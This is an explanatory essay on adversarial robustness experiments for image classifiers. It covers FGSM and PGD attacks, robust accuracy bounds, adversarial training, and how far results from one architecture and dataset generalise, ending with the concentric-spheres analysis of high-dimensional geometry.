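# Adversarial robustness experiments: what one architecture and one dataset can show, and what to report

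## What an adversarial robustness experiment measures

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. In a typical experiment, researchers take a trained classifier, alter its test images within agreed limits, and count how many it still classifies correctly. Many explanations of why networks fail under attack, and many proposed defences, are based on results from one network design and one collection of images. Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to other networks and images.

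An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that changes too small for a person to see could change a network's classification. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started with a photograph that the network GoogLeNet classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet classified the result as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

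The direction of each shift came from the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how wrong the network's output is, and its gradient shows which direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues changed all pixels at once in a single step in these directions, and called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They also explained why such small shifts are enough. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε.

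### Threat model, norms and budget

A claim of robustness needs to specify what the attacker is allowed to do. An attacker who can replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon always succeeds, and any classifier withstands an attacker who can't change the image at all. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask for a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

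The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Most experiments assume a white-box attacker, which *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines as one with access to the architecture, parameters, defence mechanism, loss function and gradients. A black-box attacker has less, perhaps only the model's answers to a limited number of queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend the white-box assumption because, as in cryptography, a defender should not count on the method staying secret.

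An attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a limit on the norm of the change, which measures its size. If an image is a list of numbers x, the attacker's change is a list δ of the same length. The L-infinity norm of δ is its largest entry, ignoring sign. The L2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest norm δ may have.

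The two norms permit quite different attacks, so a score under one can't be converted into a score under the other. Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every colour value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 such values, and changing them all by that much produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. But the L2 budget lets the attacker change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the L-infinity limit.

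Setting any budget also means assuming that no permitted change alters what the picture shows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into uniform grey. The assumption can also fail more subtly at ordinary budgets. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which robustness on small colour photographs levelled off near 90% as models and datasets grew, partly because some of the permitted images fool people as well. Real attackers need not respect a norm at all. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited" but defend them, arguing that a model which fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

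### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every change the budget permits. For a classifier f and test images x with true labels y:

robust accuracy = share of pairs (x, y) such that f(x + δ) = y for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

So robust accuracy takes the worst case within each image and averages across images. An image counts as an error if one permitted change makes the model misclassify it, even if a million others don't.

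Nobody can compute this number exactly for a network of useful size. Trying only the two extreme shifts for each of 3,072 values would require testing 2 to the power 3,072 images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general) even for single-layer networks. Researchers instead bound the number from above and below.

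An attack searches for a change to an image that makes the model misclassify it. Finding one proves that the image is not robust, but a failed search may only mean that the attack was too weak. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

Certification is a proof that an image has no adversarial example within the budget. One common method starts with the range each pixel value may take and computes, layer by layer, the range each output may take. The image is certified if the lowest possible score of the true class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class. The computed ranges are wider than the true ones, so the method fails to certify some images that are robust. The share of certified images is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

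Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured both bounds on the same networks, all with one seven-layer design. They trained some of the networks on attacked images and others with an added term that makes proofs easier. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs.

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack (upper bound) | Proved (lower bound) |
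|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | on attacked images | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | for proofs | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | on attacked images | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | for proofs | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The bounds on the last network's robust accuracy are less than one percentage point apart. For the network above it, they are about 0 and 41.99%. The "about 0" means that the verifier didn't prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds, which is not evidence that those images have adversarial examples. So, strictly, we can't tell from the table which of the two CIFAR-10 networks is more robust. Most published figures come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

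The two kinds of claim also fail in different ways. As Jung and Szyller observe, a single adversarial example inside a certified region refutes the certificate. One such example doesn't refute a claim of 42% accuracy under attack, since that figure already includes many failures. Lowering it requires a search that succeeds on more images.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the field's reference attack. It repeats the FGSM step many times and keeps the result within the budget:

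1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has left its permitted range back to the edge of that range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the classifier gets the image wrong.

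In symbols, with θ for the network's weights, L for the loss and Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack with 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. A pixel value of 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 97 and the gradient is positive at every step, the value goes to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107, and the sixth step takes it to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. An evaluator can repeat the attack from other random starts, called restarts, and count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly every time.

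The number of attack steps and restarts changes the score a good deal, even when the network's weights stay the same. One of their MNIST networks kept 95.6% accuracy against single-step FGSM, 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% with 20 steps.

To test how close PGD comes to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence for the networks they examined, on two datasets, but it does not cover defences that cause gradient masking, in which PGD lacks useful gradients even though adversarial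 examples still exist. Partly for this reason, many evaluators now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the same loop inside training. Ordinary training shows the network a batch of images, computes the loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Adversarial training first runs PGD on the batch against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The next batch meets a slightly different network, so the attack starts afresh. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

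minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the weight updates move toward the outer minimum. With seven attack steps per batch, each weight update needs about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

The method also lowers clean accuracy. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. That loss is typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 41 published robust models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture, and found a mean gap in clean accuracy of 7.92 percentage points.

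### The usual datasets and architectures

Three image collections dominate the literature.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Usual budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey, 28×28 pixels | 10 | L-infinity 0.3 (of a range of 1) |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, colour, 32×32 pixels | 10 | L-infinity 8/255; L2 0.5 |
| ImageNet | photographs, colour, commonly scaled to 224×224 pixels | 1,000 | L-infinity 4/255 |

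The MNIST budget is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. It can be that large because almost all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, so a digit stays legible under heavy changes. This makes MNIST an odd dataset for learning about photographs. Scores also vary with the dataset and budget. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The 98 CIFAR-10 models averaged 87.49% clean and 53.44% under attack. The 30 ImageNet models, attacked at half that budget, averaged 73.12% and 46.69%.

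Two families of architecture recur in these experiments. One is the convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, applying the same weights at every position. It stacks many such layers so that later ones respond to larger patterns. ResNets, which add shortcuts between layers, and their wider variants, WideResNets, are convolutional networks.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, and in each layer every patch can use information from all the others. It has less built-in bias toward local patterns than a convolutional network and has to learn more of the spatial structure from data.

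### One setting, and what lies outside it

A robust accuracy figure belongs to one setting: one architecture, trained by one recipe on one dataset and attacked under one threat model. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, spells out most of the choices involved:

- dataset: Fashion-MNIST, grey 28×28 pictures of clothing in ten classes, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing
- architecture: two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, then one fully connected layer
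- training recipe: the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, up to 75 passes through the data, and a loss that weights clean and attacked images equally
- threat model: a white-box, untargeted attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 or 0.2
- attack: PGD with 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, and three restarts

Changing a single experimental setting can overturn the result. Durgule trained one network at a budget of 0.1, and it kept 72.98% accuracy against attacks of that size but 8.35% against attacks of 0.2. A second network, trained at 0.2, kept 68.24% against attacks of 0.2. Durgule therefore limits the study's conclusions to this dataset and architecture.

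*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies the social science concepts of internal and external validity to machine learning. An experiment has internal validity if it establishes its result for the setting it tested, and external validity if the result also holds in settings it did not test. Reporting the CIFAR-10 network above as 56.1% robust, based on FGSM alone, would have been wrong even for that network. The later figure of 45.8% is a sounder bound, but it gives no information about ImageNet or transformers. Internal validity also covers causal claims. If a new defence comes with a larger network and extra training data, a higher score does not show that the defence caused the improvement.

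Running an experiment more carefully in one setting does not make its results externally valid. Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, separate the factors a study holds fixed from those it claims to generalise over, and treat the latter as random draws. They consider a study externally valid to the extent that repeating it with new draws would probably give similar results. On that view, an experiment on CIFAR-10 alone includes only one draw of the dataset factor. More restarts and random seeds reduce the uncertainty about results on CIFAR-10, but they don't measure how results vary between datasets.

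Two questions remain about any such experiment. What does a result from one setting show about untested networks and data? And what must researchers report besides a percentage so that others can compare results across settings?

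## Which claims one architecture and one dataset can support

How much a single setting can show depends on what the researchers claim. Papers on robustness contain five kinds of claim:

- Existence: this can happen. A network with high clean accuracy can fail on an image that has barely changed.
- Refutation: a claim about all cases is false.
- Mechanism: networks fail for a particular reason.
- Comparison: A is more robust than B.
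- Prevalence: networks in general behave this way.

One setting can settle a claim of existence or refute a universal claim. Claims of mechanism, comparison and prevalence need more.

### Existence and refutation

One example is enough to show that a good image classifier can fail after a change nobody would notice. GoogLeNet classified a picture of a panda as a gibbon after such a change. Anyone with the network's weights can rerun the original and altered images, so the only disputes left are whether the change stayed within the perturbation budget and whether the picture still shows a panda.

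Refuting a universal claim takes the same kind of evidence, because one counterexample is enough. The linguist Angus Grieve-Smith writes of different standards for existential and universal claims. A robustness claim is universal because it covers every change within the budget. Suppose a paper reports 80% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, and someone finds changes within that budget that bring the same network down to 20%. That refutes the claim without a second dataset. One counterexample would not refute a claim that isn't universal, such as "This defence usually helps."

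*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial examples made against VGG16, a convolutional network, also lower the accuracy of simple classifiers of an older kind. These classifiers learn from a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which divides the picture into cells and measures how strongly the edges in each cell run in each of a few directions. The paper set out to refute the hypothesis that HOG protects a classifier, which was plausible because such a coarse summary might discard the fine pattern of an adversarial change. At a budget of 4/255, the FGSM images cut the HOG classifiers' accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value.

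Hsain and colleagues trained the classifiers on clean images, then tested them on attacked versions of the same images. One classifier, a kernel support vector machine, scored 74.3% on its clean training images and 31.0% under FGSM. But it scored only 33.4% in cross-validation, which uses clean images held out of training, so much of its drop under FGSM may just be the loss of memorised answers. The linear classifier gives better evidence because it scored about the same on its training images (42.0%) as on held-out ones (41.3%), yet only 27.4% under FGSM. So HOG does not filter out the attack, at least for this classifier on this dataset, and that one case is enough to refute a general claim that it does.

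Hsain and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability "a fundamental property of image classification systems". This claim covers all image classifiers, but their evidence comes from VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with one run of each configuration, as they acknowledge in their list of limitations.

### Mechanism

An experiment in one setting can establish why something happens there if researchers change the supposed cause and hold everything else fixed. Repeating the original result doesn't establish the cause, however many times they do it. One example comes from reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and error from rewards.

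Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained small agents to find a red ball in a grid world where they could see only the cells in front of them. An LSTM, a network that carries information from each step to the next, beat a smaller network without memory by 25 percentage points. Reveron-Fonseca repeated the training with 30 random seeds, which fix random choices such as the starting weights. The LSTM did better on 29 seeds and tied on the other.

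The obvious explanation is that the LSTM remembered what it had seen, but it could also have gained an advantage by counting steps, because every episode stopped after 32 steps and the reward shrank as the steps passed. Reveron-Fonseca therefore trained further agents, some with the step number as an extra input, and tested them on 64 new maps.

| Agent | Success on new maps |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.0% |
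| LSTM with its memory erased at every step | 67.0% |
| the same, with the step number | 91.5% |
| memory-free network of about the LSTM's size | 65.1% |
| the same, with the step number | 91.7% |

The step number alone recovered about 24 of the 28 points that the LSTM lost without its memory, so most of the advantage came from knowing the time. Reveron-Fonseca also found that a simple linear model could read the step number from the LSTM's internal state, but this shows only that the information was present. The evidence that it affected performance comes from the runs with erased memory.

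Reveron-Fonseca says that all this holds for one task, one learning algorithm and small networks. The same symptom can have a different cause elsewhere. Unlike a score alone, however, a mechanism predicts where the effect should grow or fade. Under Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, for example, it should grow with the number of inputs. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 input values and an MNIST digit has 784, so with equal perturbation budgets and equal average weights the output would move 192 times as far. Average weights may well be smaller in networks with more inputs, which would change the prediction. Either way, testing it requires more than one image size.

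### Comparison

Comparing two methods on one dataset is harder than comparing two trained networks, because people intend to reuse methods on other data. Comparing the networks is fairly simple, provided the attack is equally strong against both.

Subtracting one method's score from the other's cancels any difficulty that a dataset poses equally for both, but the difference still varies between datasets. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a defence adds 2 points of robust accuracy on average across datasets, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the gains follow a bell curve, the defence lowers robust accuracy on about one dataset in four. Twenty-five seeds on CIFAR-10 could measure the gain there to within a few tenths of a point without showing whether the defence helps on other datasets. We could safely generalise from one dataset if the gain were large and had the same sign everywhere,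 but testing on one dataset can't establish that.

Training two methods with the same seed doesn't remove the effect of chance. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) notes that one seed may affect two methods quite differently, and recommends training each with several seeds and reporting the range.

Comparisons between families of architecture also need several networks from each family. This problem is well known in psychology, where Wells and Windschitl (1999) argued that researchers need several instances of a category whenever the instances may differ from one another. If an experiment on how people respond to men and women uses one man and one woman, it can't separate the effect of sex from the effects of other differences between those two people. Similarly, an experiment with one ResNet and one vision transformer can rank the two networks, but any difference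 in robustness may come from their size or some other detail unrelated to convolution or patches.

### Prevalence and the variance of an average

A claim about networks in general concerns an average over architectures and datasets. A simple model shows how little one setting says about that average. Treat each measured robust accuracy as a sum:

result = overall mean + architecture effect + dataset effect + interaction + seed noise

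The architecture effect is how far an architecture lies above or below the overall mean, averaged over datasets. The dataset effect is how far a dataset lies above or below that mean, averaged over architectures. The interaction is the part specific to the pair, for instance when a transformer does unusually badly on small images. Seed noise is the difference between repeated runs.

Suppose researchers test A architectures on each of D datasets, with S seeds per pair, and average all the results. Averaging n independent draws divides their variance by n. But all the runs on one dataset share that dataset's effect, so the experiment contains only D draws of it, however many runs there are. The variance of the average is therefore:

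var(arch)/A + var(data)/D + var(interaction)/(AD) + var(seed)/(ADS)

The number of seeds appears only in the last term. Suppose the standard deviations are 4 points between architectures, 15 between datasets, 5 for the interaction and 0.5 between seeds. Each design below uses 25 training runs. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated average and the true one.

| Architectures | Datasets | Seeds per pair | Standard error (points) |
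|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 16.3 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 15.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 5.1 |

For the single setting, the variance is 16 + 225 + 25 + 0.01. The 25 runs reduced only the last term, which comes from the seeds. Using one seed instead of 25 would have raised the standard error from 16.310 points to 16.317. A paper that calculated its error from the spread between seeds would report 0.1 points, which is correct for this architecture on this dataset but about 160 times too small for networks in general.

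The order of the rows depends on the invented numbers. If architectures varied by 15 points and datasets by 4, then 25 architectures on one dataset would do best. Researchers rarely know beforehand whether architectures or datasets vary more. This is a reason to prefer the five-by-five grid, the only one of the four designs that estimates both kinds of variation. Separating the interaction from seed noise would take at least two seeds per architecture-dataset pair.

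Hsain and colleagues tried five classifiers with eight HOG configurations, and in all 40 combinations FGSM did more damage than PGD, the reverse of the usual order. All 40 used adversarial examples from the same VGG16 network and the same CIFAR-10 images, so for a claim about attacks on neural networks in general, they count as one attacked network and one dataset rather than 40 independent results. They also don't show that the reversal is special to HOG, because AlexNet, an ordinary convolutional network included as a baseline, also did worse on the FGSM images (about 77%) than on the PGD images (about 83%).

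Reveron-Fonseca estimated real values for a similar model, with maps in place of datasets. For the small memory-free agent, the variance between maps was about 28 times the variance between seeds. With the 64 test maps, even an unlimited number of seeds would leave the agent's average success on new maps uncertain by about 7 points either way. Getting within 5 points would take about 140 maps. The gap between the two agents was easier to measure because both played the same maps. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that a margin of 5 points for this gap needed 21 seeds if the claim covered only those 64 maps, and 178 if it covered new ones.

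*DECoVaC* (Boquet, Delisle and colleagues, 2019) proposed fitting such sums with a linear mixed model, a long-established statistical tool, to separate the effects of architecture, optimiser, other training choices and plain reruns. Its demonstration compared three methods on a single dataset, miniImageNet, so it could not estimate a dataset effect. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends randomising as many sources of variation as possible, and lists the data split, data order, random augmentation, starting weights and random steps inside the network. This is sound advice, but all of these sources can vary while the architecture and dataset stay fixed.

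### Sampling error from the test images

The choice of test images adds an error of its own. Strong attacks are slow, so evaluators often attack only part of a test set. For a random sample of n images and a robust accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 50% robust accuracy, the margin of error is plus or minus 3.1 points with 1,000 images and 1.0 with 10,000. Melis and colleagues ran their verifier on ten images for the networks trained only on attacked images, which is too few for the formula behind these margins. A verifier that could prove 26% of all test images robust would still fail on all ten images in a random sample about 5% of the time.

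Two networks are easier to compare when they are tested on the same images, because only the images that exactly one of them classifies correctly affect the difference in accuracy. If there are 100 such images out of 1,000, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.0 percentage points. It would be about 4.4 points if each network were tested on a separate sample of 1,000 images.

More seeds don't remove this error when every trained network is tested on the same images, and they can disguise it. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes many training runs that differed only in their seed. Their average clean accuracy was 94.42%, but some runs passed 95%, which means over 10% fewer errors. If those runs had produced better networks, the ones that did well on one part of the test set should also have done well on another part. The paper concludes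 that the networks were hardly better, and that the differences came almost entirely from the limited number of test images. When someone trains many networks and reports the best one, its advantage over the average is therefore mostly luck with those images.

Yes-or-no verdicts are more sensitive to this kind of noise than averages are. Reveron-Fonseca used a threshold to decide whether each agent had learned the task, and replaying the same 30 saved LSTM agents with fresh random draws changed the verdict for 8 of them. Labels such as "robust" or "broken" have the same weakness when they are based on a threshold.

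### The argument in psychology, and an objection

The variance argument is much older than research on adversarial examples. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised experiments on language that tested many people on a few words, because the usual analysis treated the people as a random sample and the words as fixed. Katie Wolsiefer and colleagues, writing about tests of implicit attitudes, explain that the results of such an analysis extend to new participants only if those participants see exactly the same stimuli. In a robustness experiment, the seeds correspond to the participants and the dataset to the stimulus, so running 25 seeds on CIFAR-10 is like testing 25 people on the same word.

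Ignoring this can lead researchers to report effects that don't exist. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect and found that, in extreme cases, the standard tests reported one at least ten times as often as they should, which is at least half the time for a test with an intended error rate of 5%. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes the same criticism of brain-scanning studies. It notes that most researchers would distrust a comparison between five people in one condition and five in another, but many accept equally small samples of stimuli.

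The warnings had little effect for decades. In 2012, the subtitle of *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* still called the problem "pervasive but largely ignored". Tal Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis*, extended the argument from stimuli to tasks and research sites. He argues that psychologists clearly mean their conclusions to cover other tasks and sites, but their statistics account only for differences between people, so their sweeping verbal claims have little connection to what they measured.

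One can object that datasets and architectures are not random draws. Researchers use CIFAR-10 because it is small, free and familiar, and ResNets and WideResNets are close relatives. There is no list of all possible datasets from which to draw five, and Grieve-Smith warns that without a representative sample there is no statistical significance. The research methods blog Data Colada similarly criticises psychologists who treat whatever stimuli they happen to have as a random sample. It recommends choosing stimuli for internal validity instead, so that any effect arises for the reason the researchers propose. However, *Sampling 2*, from the European Society for Translation Studies, remarks that a strict sampling rule would make most studies virtually useless. In practice, scientists control what they think matters most and hope that the rest makes little difference.

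The objection is right that researchers shouldn't calculate a standard error from three popular image collections and present it as the uncertainty about all data. If the popular collections resemble one another more than they resemble the data people will actually use, the true error is larger than the calculated one. But the objection weakens the general claim even more. If there is no population of datasets, "networks in general" doesn't refer to anything, and researchers have to say which networks and data they mean. They might mean convolutional classifiers of everyday photographs, for example, and a reader could then judge whether CIFAR-10 is representative. They might also mean only CIFAR-10. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* allows researchers to treat the training data as fixed if everyone who uses the method will train on exactly the same data. That condition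 holds for a company that wants to protect one network trained on its own images, but not for an explanation of why neural networks are vulnerable.

### Favourable and unfavourable cases

Researchers who can't sample datasets at random can still choose them for a reason, and an unusual dataset is sometimes the best choice. In 1975, the political scientist Harry Eckstein described "least-likely" cases, in which a theory would be expected to fail. If the theory holds there, it probably holds in easier cases too. In a "most-likely" case, the theory would be expected to hold, so failure is the informative result.

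Whether a dataset is a hard or easy test depends on the claim. MNIST is easy to defend because its pixels are nearly black and white, so a defence that works there has passed only an easy test, but one that fails there will probably fail on photographs too. Carlini and colleagues use the same kind of argument to justify norm-bounded threat models.

By this standard, Hsain and colleagues chose a fairly hard case for the claim that adversarial examples fool other models. A classifier that uses edge counts has little in common with VGG16, so fooling one is more impressive than fooling another convolutional network. But their classifiers got only 23% to 41% of held-out images right even without an attack. Classifiers that weak are probably easy to fool, so the case is less hard than it looks. They also tested the classifiers only on clean, FGSM and PGD images, so we don't know whether random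 noise of the same size would have lowered accuracy as much.

An artificial dataset can also help by ruling out all but one explanation for errors. For example, when the data are points on two concentric spheres, the correct class of every point is known exactly, so a doubtful label can't explain an error. Ruling out other explanations strengthens the case that a particular mechanism causes errors on that dataset. It doesn't show how much the same mechanism contributes to errors on photographs, where all the causes that the artificial dataset removed are present again.

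An unusual dataset misleads when its peculiarity produces the effect. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid world, the time limit and the shrinking reward made counting steps useful, and the result looked like a benefit of memory. Changing the peculiar feature would directly test whether the effect remains without it. Reveron-Fonseca did not try a reward that ignores time, so part of the explanation for why the step number helped remains untested.

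Researchers also need to decide what would count against a claim before they see the results, because almost any dataset on which a method succeeded can be described afterwards as a hard one. Reveron-Fonseca decided in advance that the LSTM had to beat a memory-free network of the same size, which was given the step number, by at least 15 points, but it won by only 3.3.

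## Proofs and synthetic data: the concentric spheres

The best-known artificial dataset in research on adversarial examples consists of points on two concentric spheres. It comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), often cited by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*. Gilmer and colleagues suspected that networks fail because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, rather than because of a flaw in their design or training. This is hard to test on photographs because nobody can write down the distribution they come from, but the distribution on the spheres is known exactly, which makes proofs possible.

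Each data point is a list of 500 numbers. Half the points have Euclidean length 1, which puts them on the inner sphere, and half have length 1.3, which puts them on the outer one. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. To draw a point, Gilmer and colleagues generated 500 normally distributed random numbers and rescaled the list to the right length, so they could make as much data as they liked. Comparing a point's length with 1.15 classifies every point correctly.

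### Errors that random testing misses

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass other inputs on unchanged. The training set had 50 million different points. When they tested the network on 20 million new points, half from each sphere, it made no errors.

Next they attacked it with a variant of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after every step. This keeps the point on its own sphere, so its true class can't change. Without this restriction, an attacker would need to move only 0.15 to cross even the perfect rule's boundary. The mean distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. So although errors were too rare to turn up in 20 million draws, a typical point was much closer to an error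 than to another data point.

This dataset alone refutes the hypothesis that adversarial examples always lie off the data manifold, the surface that contains all the inputs the data distribution can produce. Several defences relied on that hypothesis. Many adversarial examples in photographs may still lie off the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that when data occupy a low-dimensional surface in a much higher-dimensional space, there are many directions off the surface in which to construct adversarial examples. A sphere in 500 dimensions has only one such direction at each point, straight in or out, so it is poorly suited to studying the mechanism they propose.

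Below 100 dimensions, the attack eventually stopped finding errors during training, though some may have remained. But at 100 dimensions, the mean distance to an error settled at about 0.7.

### The theorem

Let p be a model's accuracy on the inner sphere, n the number of dimensions and E the set of inner points that the model gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if p is at least one half, the average distance d(E) from a random inner point to the nearest error is at most of the order of:

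Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, and √500 is 22.4, so a model that is right 99% of the time has an error within about 0.10 of the average point. The argument goes as follows:

1. Fix the size of the error set at 1% of the sphere, and ask which shape keeps it as far as possible from the average point.
2. By an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes expand least, the answer is a cap: all the points beyond a certain height in one direction. Errors arranged in any other way are closer on average.
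3. Find where the cap begins. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500 = 0.045. Each one is close to normally distributed with that standard deviation, and 1% of points have a first coordinate above 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.10.
4. The average point has a first coordinate near zero, so it needs to move only about 0.10 to reach the cap.

On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98, close to the pole, and most points are far from it. In 500 dimensions, almost the whole surface lies near the equator, so a cap with 1% of it extends down to a height of 0.10. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in some high-dimensional spaces, any set that isn't tiny is close to almost every point.

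The limit rises very slowly as accuracy improves. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that on this dataset the only way to make a model much more robust is to make it much more accurate. The theorem sets no limit for a model with no errors.

### How close trained networks come to the limit

The theorem leaves open whether real networks come near the limit or have errors that are closer still. Gilmer and colleagues compared three architectures: the two-layer ReLU network, an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters, and a "quadratic network" whose single hidden layer squares its inputs. They trained each on five amounts of data, from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, with four random starts per amount, for 60 models in total. Several times during training, they measured the error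 rate and the mean distance to an error. All three architectures stayed close to the limit. A few measurements were slightly above it, probably because PGD sometimes misses the nearest error and so overestimates the distance.

The proof covers every model, so testing more architectures could not overturn the limit. But the claim that trained networks come close to the limit is empirical. It is based on three designs and leaves out the most accurate networks, because Gilmer and colleagues estimated error rates from a million random points and excluded networks that made too few errors to count. The network in the first experiment was that accurate. Even if it got three in every 10 million inner points wrong, about the highest rate consistent with its making no errors on random test points, the theorem would allow a mean distance of 0.22 to the nearest error, and the attack found errors at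 0.18. So the theorem doesn't fully account for how close that network's errors were.

The quadratic network is simple enough to check exactly. After a rotation of the input, its boundary between the classes is an ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

The network classifies every point correctly if each coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. With unlimited data, training put all 500 coefficients in that range, and the network had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, the network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the range (the paper says 325 in one place and 394 in another). A random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so the errors in the coefficients average out, but an attacker can shift the length onto the axes where the errors are worst.

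Gilmer and colleagues also started the network from a perfect solution and then trained it. Within 1,000 steps it had adversarial examples. The average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose, because training directly reduces the average loss, not the number of errors.

### Other classifiers on the same spheres

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) constructed a robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. The method links any two points less than about 1.49 apart. In high dimensions, two random inner points are nearly always about 1.41 apart, two outer points 1.84, and an inner and an outer point 1.64. The inner points therefore form one linked cluster and the outer points stay isolated, so a new point's links show its class. Moving the new point by up to 0.0375 doesn't change its links. The paper proved that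 this works for all but a tiny share of points, which shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

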